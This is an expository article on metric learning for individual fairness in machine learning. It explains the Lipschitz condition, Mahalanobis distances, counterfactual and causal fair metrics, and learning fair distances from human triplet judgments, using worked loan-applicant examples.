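# Metric learning for individual fairness: giving similar people similar embeddings despite different sensitive attributes

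## Fairness as a condition on distances between people

Individual fairness requires automated decisions to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. For example, two loan applicants who are equally likely to repay should have about the same chance of a loan, whatever their race or gender. To apply this standard, someone has to decide how similar any two people are. Researchers usually express this similarity as a distance, a number that is smaller the more similar two people are. A distance built for this purpose is called a fair metric.

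In metric learning, an older field of machine learning, an algorithm learns a distance from examples or human judgments. The result is often an embedding, a vector that a model assigns to each person, text or image so that similar ones lie close together. Combining metric learning with individual fairness means learning a distance or embedding in which a difference in a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, adds nothing to the distance between two people who are otherwise alike for the task.

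### Group rates and their gaps

Most work on fairness in machine learning compares groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires each outcome to occur at the same rate in every group. For example, a lender must approve the same share of applicants from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. This criterion requires equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. An auditor who knows everyone's group can check either criterion by counting. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, say group criteria dominate in practice because they are easy to measure. Individual fairness remains less common in deployed systems because similarity is hard to specify.

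Equal rates still leave a lot of room for mistreatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which introduced individual fairness to machine learning, describes a firm that meets demographic parity by picking unqualified members of a minority, then uses their poor record to justify rejecting the minority later. It also describes an advertiser that shows a product to two groups at equal rates, but chooses people who are likely to want it in one group and people who are not in the other. Nearly all the business then comes from the first group.

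Equalized odds rules out some of this, since it takes into account who would repay. But Hardt and colleagues call their own criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint statistics of predictions, true outcomes and group membership, not on the applicants' features. Two people with nearly identical files can therefore get opposite answers without changing the rates it compares.

### A bound on every pair

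Dwork and colleagues put the requirement on pairs of people instead. Their classifier M takes a person x and returns M(x), a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. Write d(x, y) for the distance between two people under the fair metric, and D for a measure of the gap between two distributions. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

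D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

This is called the Lipschitz condition, after the mathematical term for a function whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still treat it as the canonical formulation. They write the multiple as a constant c in front of d, while the original version absorbs it into the units of d.

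The simplest choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the absolute difference between the two approval probabilities.

Suppose a lender holds two numbers on each applicant, a repayment record r and a neighbourhood score n. The neighbourhood score is a proxy for group membership, meaning a separate variable that carries information about the sensitive attribute. Applicant 1 belongs to group S and has (r, n) = (0.8, 0.2). Applicant 2 belongs to group T and has (0.8, 0.9). Applicant 3, also from T, has (0.3, 0.9). Applicants 1 and 2 have the same repayment record but live in different places. If neighbourhood should not matter for a loan, they are a comparable pair, which means two individuals who differ only in ways that should not matter for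 the task.

| Pair | Ordinary distance | Distance with zero weight on n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

Ordinary straight-line distance puts applicant 2 nearer to applicant 3, who has a much worse record, than to applicant 1, whose record is the same as applicant 2's. A Lipschitz condition built on that distance therefore gives almost no protection. A lender could approve applicant 2 with certainty, applicant 3 with probability 0.5 and applicant 1 with probability 0.3 without violating the condition for any pair. Applicant 1, from S, would then have worse odds than applicant 3, from T, despite having a far stronger record.

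If n instead has zero weight, applicants 1 and 2 are at distance 0, so they must have the same approval probability. The approval probabilities of applicants 2 and 3 may differ by at most 0.5. The condition is the same in both cases, so the protection comes entirely from the choice of distance.

The distance d between two different people can be 0. A metric in the strict mathematical sense separates distinct points, but Dwork and colleagues drop that requirement in a footnote. They need d only to be non-negative, symmetric, and zero between a person and themselves. The zeros are the useful part for fairness, because people at distance 0 must be treated the same.

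They also consider a stricter choice for D, the largest logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. Suppose applicant 2 has a 0.8 chance of approval. Under total variation, applicant 3's chance can be as low as 0.3. The ratio version caps applicant 3's chance of refusal at 0.2 × e^0.5, about 0.33, so the chance of approval is at least about 0.67. A practical advantage is that distances can exceed 1, so very dissimilar people can be very far apart. The ratio comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that a published statistic hardly changes when one person's record enters or leaves the database. The fairness definition generalises that guarantee from databases to people.

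### Why the outcomes are random

Fairness is defined in terms of chances because a deterministic rule needs a cutoff, and two people just either side of it get opposite decisions however similar they are. In the loan example with zero weight on n, the only deterministic rules that pass are to approve everyone and to refuse everyone. Applicants 1 and 2 must get the same decision, and applicant 3 must get it too, because opposite decisions differ by 1 and the bound for applicant 3 is 0.5.

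Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved a general version in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. Suppose people's features fill a convex region, and a decision-maker draws one rule at random from a finite family of deterministic rules, at least one of which is not constant. Then the family violates the exact Lipschitz condition for some pair of people. The unavoidable violation is on the order of one divided by the number of rules, so it shrinks as the family grows.

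Randomness has its own drawbacks. The same person may get different answers on two applications, and someone who can keep applying will eventually be approved. The Lipschitz condition equalises probabilities, which doesn't guarantee equal results. If applicants 1 and 2 each have a 0.5 chance of approval and the lender flips a separate coin for each, they receive different decisions half the time.

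Wu and colleagues analyse a fix in which the lender draws one random threshold between 0 and 1 for all applicants and approves everyone whose approval probability reaches it. The chance that two people receive different decisions then equals the difference between their probabilities, so the bound also holds for the decisions, and applicants 1 and 2 always get the same answer. However, the number of loans varies more. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the lender makes either two loans or none, whereas separate coin tosses would often have produced one. An earlier method kept the totals steady by giving people nearly independent thresholds, but Wu and colleagues showed that it can be almost as unfair to similar people as deciding every case by a coin toss. They also built a compromise that makes nearby people likely to share a threshold, with a modest loss of fairness.

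### Picking the most useful fair classifier

A classifier that gives everyone the same distribution over outcomes always satisfies the Lipschitz condition, because the left-hand side is 0 for every pair and distances are never negative. So a fair classifier exists for any metric, but it may be useless. For example, a lender that approves each applicant with probability 0.4, regardless of their application, is fair in this sense.

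The condition must therefore be combined with a measure of usefulness. Dwork and colleagues use a loss function L(x, a), which measures how bad outcome a is for the decision-maker when the person is x. They then look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each person, and the expected loss is a weighted sum of them. The requirement that two probabilities differ by at most d(x, y) splits into two linear inequalities, and the requirement that each person's probabilities add up to 1 is also linear. The problem is therefore a linear program, a type of optimisation that standard software can solve in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes.

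Suppose the lender gains 1 unit from each loan to applicants 1 and 2 and loses 1 unit on a loan to applicant 3. With no fairness condition, it would approve the first two, refuse the third and earn 2 units. With zero weight on n, the best fair solution approves applicants 1 and 2 with certainty and applicant 3 with probability 0.5, for an expected profit of 1.5 units.

If the loss on applicant 3 rises to 3 units, keeping applicant 3 at 0.5 is no longer the most profitable choice. The best solution now gives applicant 3 nothing and lowers applicants 1 and 2 to 0.5 each, for a profit of 1. The switch happens at a loss of 2. Both solutions are fair under the same metric, although the first is generous to a weak applicant and the second is harsh to two strong ones. The Lipschitz condition does not rank them because it only limits differences in how applicants are treated.

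This freedom is deliberate. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two advertisers share a metric of creditworthiness, and one looks for people with good credit while the other looks for people with bad credit. Neither can treat people differently if the metric places them together. A lender with a grudge against the neighbourhoods of group S can choose any loss function, but to refuse applicant 1 it must also refuse applicant 2 and give up a profitable loan.

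The Lipschitz condition does not guarantee demographic parity. In the generous solution above, the approval rate is 1 for group S and 0.75 for group T, because T includes applicant 3. The condition forces the two rates to be close only when the groups' distributions are close under the metric.

The linear program also has practical limits. With 10,000 applicants, it must constrain about 50 million pairs, and it assigns probabilities only to those applicants, so the solution includes no rule for a new one. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, showed that exact individual fairness on a training sample does not carry over to the population the sample came from, and that requiring it can make even simple learning tasks computationally intractable. Their relaxed version allows a small probability that a random pair of people will be similar but receive dissimilar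 treatment. This property generalises to the population, and they gave efficient algorithms that achieve it for linear and logistic predictors.

Zhao and Ng loosen the condition differently. They compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for that person's neighbours. This gives each person a score, whereas the original condition gives a list of pairs that violate it. If all neighbouring pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition, every score is small. But small scores don't guarantee that the condition holds, because a neighbour treated better and a neighbour treated worse can cancel out in the average. The choice of distance matters just as much here. Under ordinary distance with a cut-off of 0.6, applicant 2's only neighbour is applicant 3. With zero weight on n and a cut-off of 0.4, it is applicant 1.

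### Who was supposed to supply the distance

Dwork and colleagues did not want the decision-maker to choose d, because they distrusted the "vendor", the party that wants to classify people. Their example came from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about [x+1], an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. The bank Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor first.

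In their scheme, a trusted data owner, here the network, holds the personal data and runs the fair classifier, while the vendor supplies only its loss function. If the vendor sees only the segment, the guarantee holds whatever the vendor does next, because applying any further rule to the segments, random or not, preserves the Lipschitz condition.

They expected a regulatory body to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, in public, with the metric open to discussion and continual refinement. Ideally, it would capture who is truly similar for the task. Otherwise, it would be the best approximation society could agree on, though whether such agreement is possible is disputed. They pointed out that institutions already use such distances without calling them that, in credit scores and in the formulas colleges use to combine grades and test results, and they argued for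 making these public.

The need for a similarity metric was the framework's weak point from the start, and its inventors called obtaining one among the framework's most challenging aspects. Hardt and colleagues gave the difficulty of finding a suitable metric as a reason to work with true outcomes instead. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) reports that people had dismissed individual fairness as impractical because most machine learning tasks have no widely accepted measure of similarity.

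*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists individual fairness among the few approaches that work when privacy law or personal reluctance keeps race and gender out of the data. It also repeats the complaint that the metric depends on context and often takes expert input. Some demographic knowledge is still needed, too. Checking the Lipschitz condition takes no group labels, but deciding that a neighbourhood score is a proxy for a sensitive attribute requires knowing something about who lives where.

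Dwork and colleagues suggested that existing machine learning techniques could build part of the metric, especially the distances between members of the same group, while comparisons across groups might need human insight. They imagined a panel of experts who could state the correct distance for any pair at a price, and asked how few questions to the panel would be enough.

### Learning a distance from examples

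Researchers in metric learning had been working on a version of that question for about a decade, for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002) observed that an algorithm can cluster the same data in many plausible ways. A user who disliked the result had to adjust the distance by hand until the clusters looked right. They proposed asking the user for examples of similar items and computing the distance from those.

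The two standard kinds of example are pairs and triplets. A pair is labelled "similar" or "dissimilar". A triplet records whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k, a question called a triplet query. *metric-learn* (de Vazelhes, Carey and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a software package for the field, illustrates both with photographs of faces. People can quickly decide whether two photographs show the same person, so pairs suit that task. Hair colour varies continuously and is hard to label exactly, so it is easier to give a relative judgment.

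An algorithm then searches for the distance that agrees best with the examples. In the general form that Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, set out, it minimises a penalty for violated examples plus a second term that keeps the distance simple. The search needs a family of candidate distances, and the most common family is the Mahalanobis distance. For two people with feature vectors x and y it is

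d_K(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)),

where K is a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. The name goes back to a 1936 statistical distance in which K is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the data; metric learning keeps the formula and lets the algorithm choose K. The entries on the diagonal of K weight single features, and the other entries let features act in combination. K must be positive semidefinite, which means that the quantity under the root is never negative. The result is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and it may be 0 for two different people, which is exactly the latitude that fairness needs.

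Every positive semidefinite matrix can be written as K = AAᵀ for some matrix A. Putting this into the formula gives

(x − y)ᵀ AAᵀ (x − y) = ‖Aᵀx − Aᵀy‖².

The right-hand side is the squared ordinary distance between Aᵀx and Aᵀy. So if we embed each person x linearly as Aᵀx, the Mahalanobis distance between two people is the ordinary distance between their embeddings. Choosing K is therefore equivalent to choosing A, although A is not unique, since rotating all the embedded points leaves every distance unchanged. (Many authors write the matrix as M = LᵀL, with L in place of Aᵀ.)

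In the loan example, ordinary distance corresponds to the identity matrix. Giving n zero weight corresponds to the matrix K with 1 in the position for r and 0 everywhere else. For this K, A is the single column (1, 0)ᵀ, and each applicant's embedding is the number r. The embeddings are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, so applicants 1 and 2 have the same embedding. More generally, if K sends some direction in feature space to zero, then moving a person along that direction changes no distances, and the embedding has fewer dimensions than the original data. For a fair metric, the directions sent to zero are those along which people differ in ways that should not count.

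Two people with the same embedding are at distance 0, so a classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for d_K must give them the same probabilities. Such a classifier can therefore depend on x only through Aᵀx. The lender's approval probability must depend only on r, and it can rise by at most 0.1 when r rises by 0.1.

### How far the examples pin down the distance

The method of Xing and colleagues uses pairs. As Bellet and colleagues describe it, the algorithm finds the matrix that maximizes the total distance across dissimilar pairs while keeping the total squared distance across similar pairs at or below 1. An early method by Schultz and Joachims uses triplets. It adds a penalty whenever the squared distance from person i to the less similar person does not exceed the squared distance from i to the more similar one by at least 1.

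Suppose an arbiter, the human judge whose answers guide the fair metric, finds applicant 2 more similar to applicant 1 than to applicant 3. Let K be diagonal, with weight w_r on the repayment record and w_n on the neighbourhood score. The answer then implies 0.49 w_n < 0.25 w_r, so the weight on neighbourhood must be less than about 51% of the weight on record. If we add an applicant with (0.7, 0.9), and the arbiter finds applicant 2 more similar to applicant 1 than to the new one, the limit falls to about 2%. Sharper comparisons lower it further, but no finite set of such answers brings it to zero. A designer who wants a weight of exactly zero has to impose it or treat "similar" pairs as pairs at distance 0.

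A more serious gap is that triplet queries do not determine the scale of the distances. Multiplying K by 4 doubles every distance without changing the answer to any triplet query, but it loosens the Lipschitz condition. Applicants 2 and 3 would move from 0.5 apart to 1 apart, and the lender could then approve one and refuse the other with certainty. Fixing the scale by a convention, such as a margin of 1, therefore also sets how much inequality is allowed, possibly by accident.

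In *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017) worked out how many triplet answers are needed to learn the metric. If people have p features and the right embedding has k dimensions, the number of answers grows roughly in proportion to k × p. With 100 features and 5 dimensions, that is on the order of 500 answers, whereas a general 100 × 100 symmetric matrix has 5,050 free entries. One of their results is discouraging for fairness. Even when only a few features matter and the rest, including proxies, have zero weight, learning the metric is in the worst case no easier than learning any other low-dimensional metric.

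They also distinguish predicting the arbiter's answers from recovering the matrix K behind them. Prediction is enough for most uses of metric learning, such as search or clustering. Individual fairness needs something closer to recovery, because its bound uses the distances themselves. Jain and colleagues showed that recovery is possible when the true matrix is low-dimensional and the analyst knows how the arbiter's error rate depends on the difference between the two distances being compared. The arbiter's errors give some information about scale, because they are more frequent when the two distances are nearly equal. But this scale comes from the arbiter's error rate, so someone still has to convert it into differences in approval probability.

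Linear embeddings are popular largely because the search for K is usually a convex problem, so the algorithm can find the best solution. Bellet and colleagues also note that linear metrics are less prone to fitting noise than nonlinear ones. But linear embeddings cannot represent some rules. For example, no weighting of r and n can make neighbourhood matter for farm loans and not for car loans, unless someone adds a feature for the combination. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends guarantees for learning from triplets to kernel methods, which apply a linear embedding after a fixed nonlinear transformation of the data. With no transformation, the problem reduces to learning a Mahalanobis distance. A neural network learns the transformation as well. The network is then the encoder, the model that computes the embedding, and the distance between two people is the ordinary distance between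 their embeddings.

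## What it means to ignore a sensitive attribute

Ignoring a sensitive attribute can mean at least three things, and a system can do one without doing the others. Here G is the sensitive attribute, g and g′ are two of its values, and x is everything else in a person's file.

Omission means leaving the attribute out of the input. The classifier M then gives the same answer whatever the attribute column contains:

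M(x, g) = M(x, g′) for every x.

Invariance is a condition on the fair metric. Two people who differ only in the attribute and its proxies must be at distance zero, or nearly so:

d((x, g), (x′, g′)) ≤ ε for every comparable pair,

where ε is zero or a small tolerance.

Independence is a condition on groups. If Z is the embedding of a randomly chosen person, Z must have the same distribution in every group:

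P(Z ∈ B | G = g) = P(Z ∈ B | G = g′) for every set B of possible embeddings.

### Omission and redundant encodings

The lender in the loan example never sees group membership, so it satisfies omission. But the neighbourhood score n is 0.2 for the applicant from S and 0.9 for both applicants from T. A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 0.5 refuses exactly the members of S.

Other data in a file can reveal a sensitive attribute, which Dwork and colleagues call a redundant encoding. The best-known case is redlining, or denying financial services to certain neighbourhoods because most residents are poor or people of colour. Online histories make the problem worse. Dwork and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could predict whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends, so deleting that field from his profile would hide very little. A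 redundant encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it is there.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between deliberately omitting a sensitive attribute and not having it. The model receives the same file either way, but only a lender that holds the attribute can check whether n encodes it.

### Invariance does not give independence

With zero weight on n, the three applicants have embeddings 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Applicants 1 and 2, the comparable pair, now have the same embedding, so invariance holds. Independence fails because everyone in S has embedding 0.8, while half of T has 0.3. An embedding of 0.3 therefore reveals that the applicant is in T. This information comes from the repayment record, which the metric treats as a legitimate difference.

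Making the embedding Z independent of the sensitive attribute matters when someone else builds a classifier on it. Suppose a second lender sees only Z and approves each applicant with probability h(Z). Its approval rate in a group is the average of h(Z) over that group. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, the two averages are equal for every possible h. Every classifier that sees only the embedding therefore satisfies demographic parity, even one designed to discriminate.

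When the distributions differ, the gap in approval rates can be as large as the total variation distance between them. That distance is 0.5 in the loan example, and a lender who approves applicants at 0.8 and refuses those at 0.3 produces a gap of that size. This rule violates the Lipschitz condition, which would limit the gap to 0.25. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) uses total variation to measure the fairness of an embedding for this reason. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) proves a similar bound using mutual information, which measures how much the embedding reveals about the group. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) builds on that bound because the bound covers all downstream models and tasks.

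Invariance gives applicants 1 and 2 identical embeddings, so even the second lender must treat them alike. If their embeddings were merely close, guaranteeing similar treatment would also require the Lipschitz condition.

Independence makes errors unavoidable when groups differ in the outcome the lender wants to predict. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if the groups' repayment rates differ by Δ, any classifier with demographic parity has an error rate of at least Δ/2 in at least one group. With repayment rates of 90% and 60%, the lender must misjudge at least 15% of one group.

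Independence also protects only the groups that someone has listed. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that must reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else. The advertiser can meet that requirement and still, within the HIV-positive group, concentrate its adverts on people with AIDS.

Independence can break invariance. Suppose two applicants in group S have records of 0.9 and 0.7, and two in group T have records of 0.7 and 0.5. Subtracting each group's average gives embeddings of 0.1 and −0.1 in both groups, so independence holds. But the two applicants with a record of 0.7 are now 0.2 apart. If a record means the same thing in both groups, that is unfair. If some injustice lowered every record in T by 0.2, the subtraction corrects for it, and the applicant with 0.9 in S is similar to the applicant with 0.7 in T. The designer has to know why the records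 differ to tell which case applies.

### Why a metric may need the attribute

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the attribute is a mistake. In one culture, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance. In another culture, the reverse is true. An organisation that wants the most talented people, but knows only the second culture, recruits from finance. It gets the most talented students from the second culture and the less talented students from the first.

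Suppose half of each culture studies each subject, and the embedding is simply the subject. The organisation satisfies omission, since culture is not in the input, and independence, since the subjects are equally common in both cultures. An engineer from the first culture should be close to a finance student from the second, but no metric can place them that way without using culture. The organisation's metric instead puts two finance students from different cultures at distance zero, which looks like invariance but pairs the wrong students.

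Even with culture in the data, a linear embedding can't group people by talent while keeping the talented and less talented apart. It would have to put the two talented groups at distance zero from each other, and do the same for the two less talented groups. If culture and subject are each coded as 0 or 1, the embedding must then map both diagonal directions to zero, which puts everyone at the same point. This rule also needs a combined feature or a nonlinear encoder.

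### Changing the attribute changes other things

An obvious way to find a comparable pair is to copy a person's file and change only the entry for race or gender. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a fair loan decision as one that would stay the same if the applicant's race or gender changed and all other attributes stayed constant. However, *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that gender influences other features, so an applicant of a different gender would probably differ in other entries too.

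Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, handled this with a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors U. Write Ŷ(g′) for the prediction that a person would receive had the attribute been g′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(g) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(g′) = y | X = x, G = g)

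for every person, every prediction y and every alternative value g′. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual features are x and g.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, work through an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, and the causal model for income is 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and U is a person's background term. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his background term is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Setting N to 0 and keeping U at 0.2 gives him a counterfactual income of 0.7. The classifier is fair to Bob if it gives the same prediction at 0.7 as at 0.9. Changing only his nationality entry would describe a different person, an immigrant with an income of 0.9 and a background term of 0.4.

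Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show how omitting race can create unfairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. In a simple linear version, the preference for red is X = G + U and the accident rate is U, where G is race and U is aggressiveness. If the insurer sets prices by a regression on X alone, it charges members of that race more than equally aggressive drivers of other races. If it uses both X and G, the regression recovers U = X − G and equally aggressive drivers pay the same, so the insurer needs to know race to remove its effect.

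In the previous section's notation, the right distance here is |(x − g) − (x′ − g′)|. This is a Mahalanobis distance on the pair (x, g) that gives zero weight to the direction in which x and g increase by the same amount. If it gave zero weight only to g, a driver and that driver's counterfactual would still be 1 apart.

Including the sensitive attribute in a regression does not always remove its influence on the predictions. In Kusner and colleagues' other example, a city predicts crime from arrest records. Because of segregated housing, race affects where people live, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A regression on neighbourhood and race still produces predictions that depend on race. The remedy is to estimate the background factors first and predict from those alone.

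They tried this on survey data about 21,790 law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and entrance exam scores, so one of their predictors estimated each grade and score from race and sex, subtracted the estimate, and used only the remainder. Its typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that omitted race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. When they simulated counterfactual students, the predictions of the model that omitted race and sex shifted when race changed, but hardly at all when sex changed, because sex had little effect on the scores. The simulation used their assumed causal model, so its results follow from their assumptions and can't confirm them.

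### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness is a form of invariance in which each comparable pair is a person and that person's counterfactual. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that it amounts to demographic parity, a group criterion. They reported that two simple benchmark algorithms were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. Silva (2024), a co-author of the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, showed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither criterion implies the other in general.

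Counterfactual fairness can hold without parity because a predictor may use anything that the attribute does not cause. For example, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) has a causal diagram in which birthplace influences race. A predictor that uses only birthplace would be counterfactually fair, since changing someone's race would not change their birthplace, yet its average score could differ by race. Kusner and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that the causes of a sensitive attribute should normally count as sensitive too. When the attribute and the prediction have no common causes, counterfactual fairness can imply parity, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that it does in a model of university admissions.

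For the other direction, suppose a predictor scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If the features follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, so parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also requires that each person would have had the same standing in the other group. We cannot verify this from data, because each person is observed in only one group. If X = G + U, everyone keeps their standing and the two criteria agree, but that equation is an assumption about individuals that even an experiment could not fully test. Silva's counterexamples seem to refute the claim that the criteria are equivalent, though they do not affect Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark results.

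The designer also has to decide which effects of the attribute are unfair. Kusner and colleagues discuss admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate partly because they applied to more competitive courses. A designer who regards the choice of course as free can use a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness, which lets the predictor use that choice and removes only the direct effect of gender. A designer who thinks culture pushed women towards those courses would also want to remove the effect of gender that passes through course choice.

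Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, take a stricter approach. They treat two people as equal if they would be equal in a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, where the sensitive attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, direct or indirect. Dwork and colleagues instead judge similarity in the real world. In the fictitious world, a predictor automatically satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, because neither the features nor the outcome depends on the group.

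Nobody can observe that world, so Leininger and colleagues approximate it by adjusting the data. In simulations and on US mortgage records, enforcing fairness on the adjusted data did not reduce predictive performance, but they measured performance against adjusted outcomes. A lender's income depends on real repayments, so enforcing fairness could still cost it money.

### Building the causal model into the distance

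A causal model can also supply the fair metric itself. In *Causal Fair Metric*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023) require the distance between a person and each of that person's counterfactual "twins" to be zero, and small changes in the other background factors to produce small distances. They proved that any such metric is a distance between embeddings that contain only the background factors behind the non-sensitive features.

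Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give an example with gender, education and income. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women. Education equals gender plus a background term, and income equals gender plus twice education plus another background term. A man with education 1 and income 1 has background terms 0 and −2. His female twin has the same background terms, so her education is 0 and her income is −2. Distances in the table are sums of absolute differences, first in education and income, then in the background terms.

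| Woman compared with the man at (1, 1) | Distance in education and income | Distance in background terms |
|---|---|---|
| Same education and income (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| His causal twin (0, −2) | 4 | 0 |

The two distances disagree about which woman is comparable to him.

Using this metric requires the equations, which data alone cannot supply. In the 2023 paper, Ehyaei and colleagues adapt an example of two causal models that share the same causal graph, fit any dataset equally well and predict the same result for every possible experiment. Yet for the same person, the twin's third feature is 0 in one model and at its maximum in the other, and more data would never show which twin is right.

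They therefore used metric learning, training neural networks to compute the embedding with three kinds of labels: exact distances, near-or-far judgments on pairs, and triplets. On the Adult census data, the networks had to predict whether two people were within 0.1 of each other. They were right 95% of the time after training on distances, 82% after near-or-far labels and 62% after triplets. The weak result for triplets is unsurprising, since the test depends on the scale of the distances, which triplets do not fix. Specifying how many background factors the network should look for improved accuracy.

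The labels in these experiments came from causal models that Ehyaei and colleagues specified beforehand. The results show that a network can recover a causal metric from good answers, but not that a human arbiter could give such answers. An arbiter would have to judge how similar two people are after mentally removing every effect of gender or race on their education and income.

A 2025 paper assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus a background term. A method that fits these functions can then compute the background terms by subtraction. The paper proves that if the error in the estimated metric shrinks as the sample grows, the extra worst-case loss of a classifier trained with that metric shrinks too. It acknowledges that real causal relationships may not have this additive form.

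Even the causal graph, which records only what causes what, is often uncertain. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs for ten variables. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full graphs are rarely available, and that researchers instead use partial graphs or methods that reduce the attribute's influence without a graph.

Valério and colleagues instead run a graph-finding algorithm on many resamples of the data and repeat the fairness audit for each graph it returns, which gives a range of results rather than a single verdict. In a test on artificial data with three variables, a logistic regression's scores for the same person's counterfactuals varied a lot from graph to graph. Constraining the algorithm to place the sensitive attribute before the other two variables cut the average variance from 0.0126 to 0.0006. A false constraint, which ruled out a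 real effect of the attribute, left the variance nearly as high as with no constraint. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the graph only, because the audit fits one set of equations to each graph. It therefore can't detect a rival model with the same graph but different counterfactuals.

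## Learning the metric from human judgments of similarity

A designer without a causal model can instead ask people who is similar to whom. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, worked out how to do this with a limited number of questions. The method assumes that people can often recognise unfair treatment even when they can't state a rule for it, so a human arbiter answers questions about particular individuals instead of writing down a formula. Ilvento also assumes that the arbiter knows the field, answers honestly and has no explicit biases. These are strong assumptions, open to both moral and practical objections.

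In this scheme, triplet queries are easier to answer than numerical ones, in which a person has to give a number, such as the distance between two loan applicants on a scale from 0 to 1. Few people have practice at this, and it gets harder with each question because every new number has to be consistent with the earlier ones. Ilvento therefore uses triplet queries wherever possible, and adds a small number of numerical ones because triplet answers don't determine the scale of the distances.

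### Why a distance may be too small but not too large

Let D be the arbiter's distance and D′ an estimate that never exceeds it. If a classifier keeps the gap between any two people's approval probabilities at or below D′, it also keeps the gap at or below D. The classifier is therefore fair under the arbiter's distance, even though nobody knows that distance exactly.

An estimate that is too large can allow unfair treatment. If the arbiter places two applicants 0.1 apart and the estimate is 0.4, a lender could approve one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5 and still pass a check against the estimate.

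Ilvento uses the name submetric for an estimate that errs on the safe side. More exactly, D′ is an α-submetric if, for every pair,

D′(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + α,

where α is a small allowance for error. Subtracting α from every estimate, and replacing negative results with 0, removes the allowance.

Underestimates can still restrict the lender unnecessarily. For example, an estimate that puts everyone at distance 0 is a valid submetric, but it forces the lender to treat all applicants alike. So Ilvento also tracks how many pairs retain a decent fraction of their true distance.

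### Measuring from one person

The construction starts from a single person r, called the representative. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from r to x is no greater than the distance by way of y:

D(r, x) ≤ D(r, y) + D(x, y).

Moving D(r, y) to the left gives D(r, x) − D(r, y) ≤ D(x, y). Swapping x and y gives the same bound for D(r, y) − D(r, x). Together they give

|D(r, x) − D(r, y)| ≤ D(x, y).

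The left-hand side is therefore a submetric, and computing it requires only the distances from r. For 1,000 people, that is 999 distances instead of one for each of the 499,500 pairs.

Suppose two people are at distances 0.2 and 0.25 from r. The lower bound on the distance between them is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, but the true distance could be as large as 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, because they may differ from r in completely different ways. A lender that relies on the bound must give them nearly equal chances even if the arbiter sees a clear difference between them.

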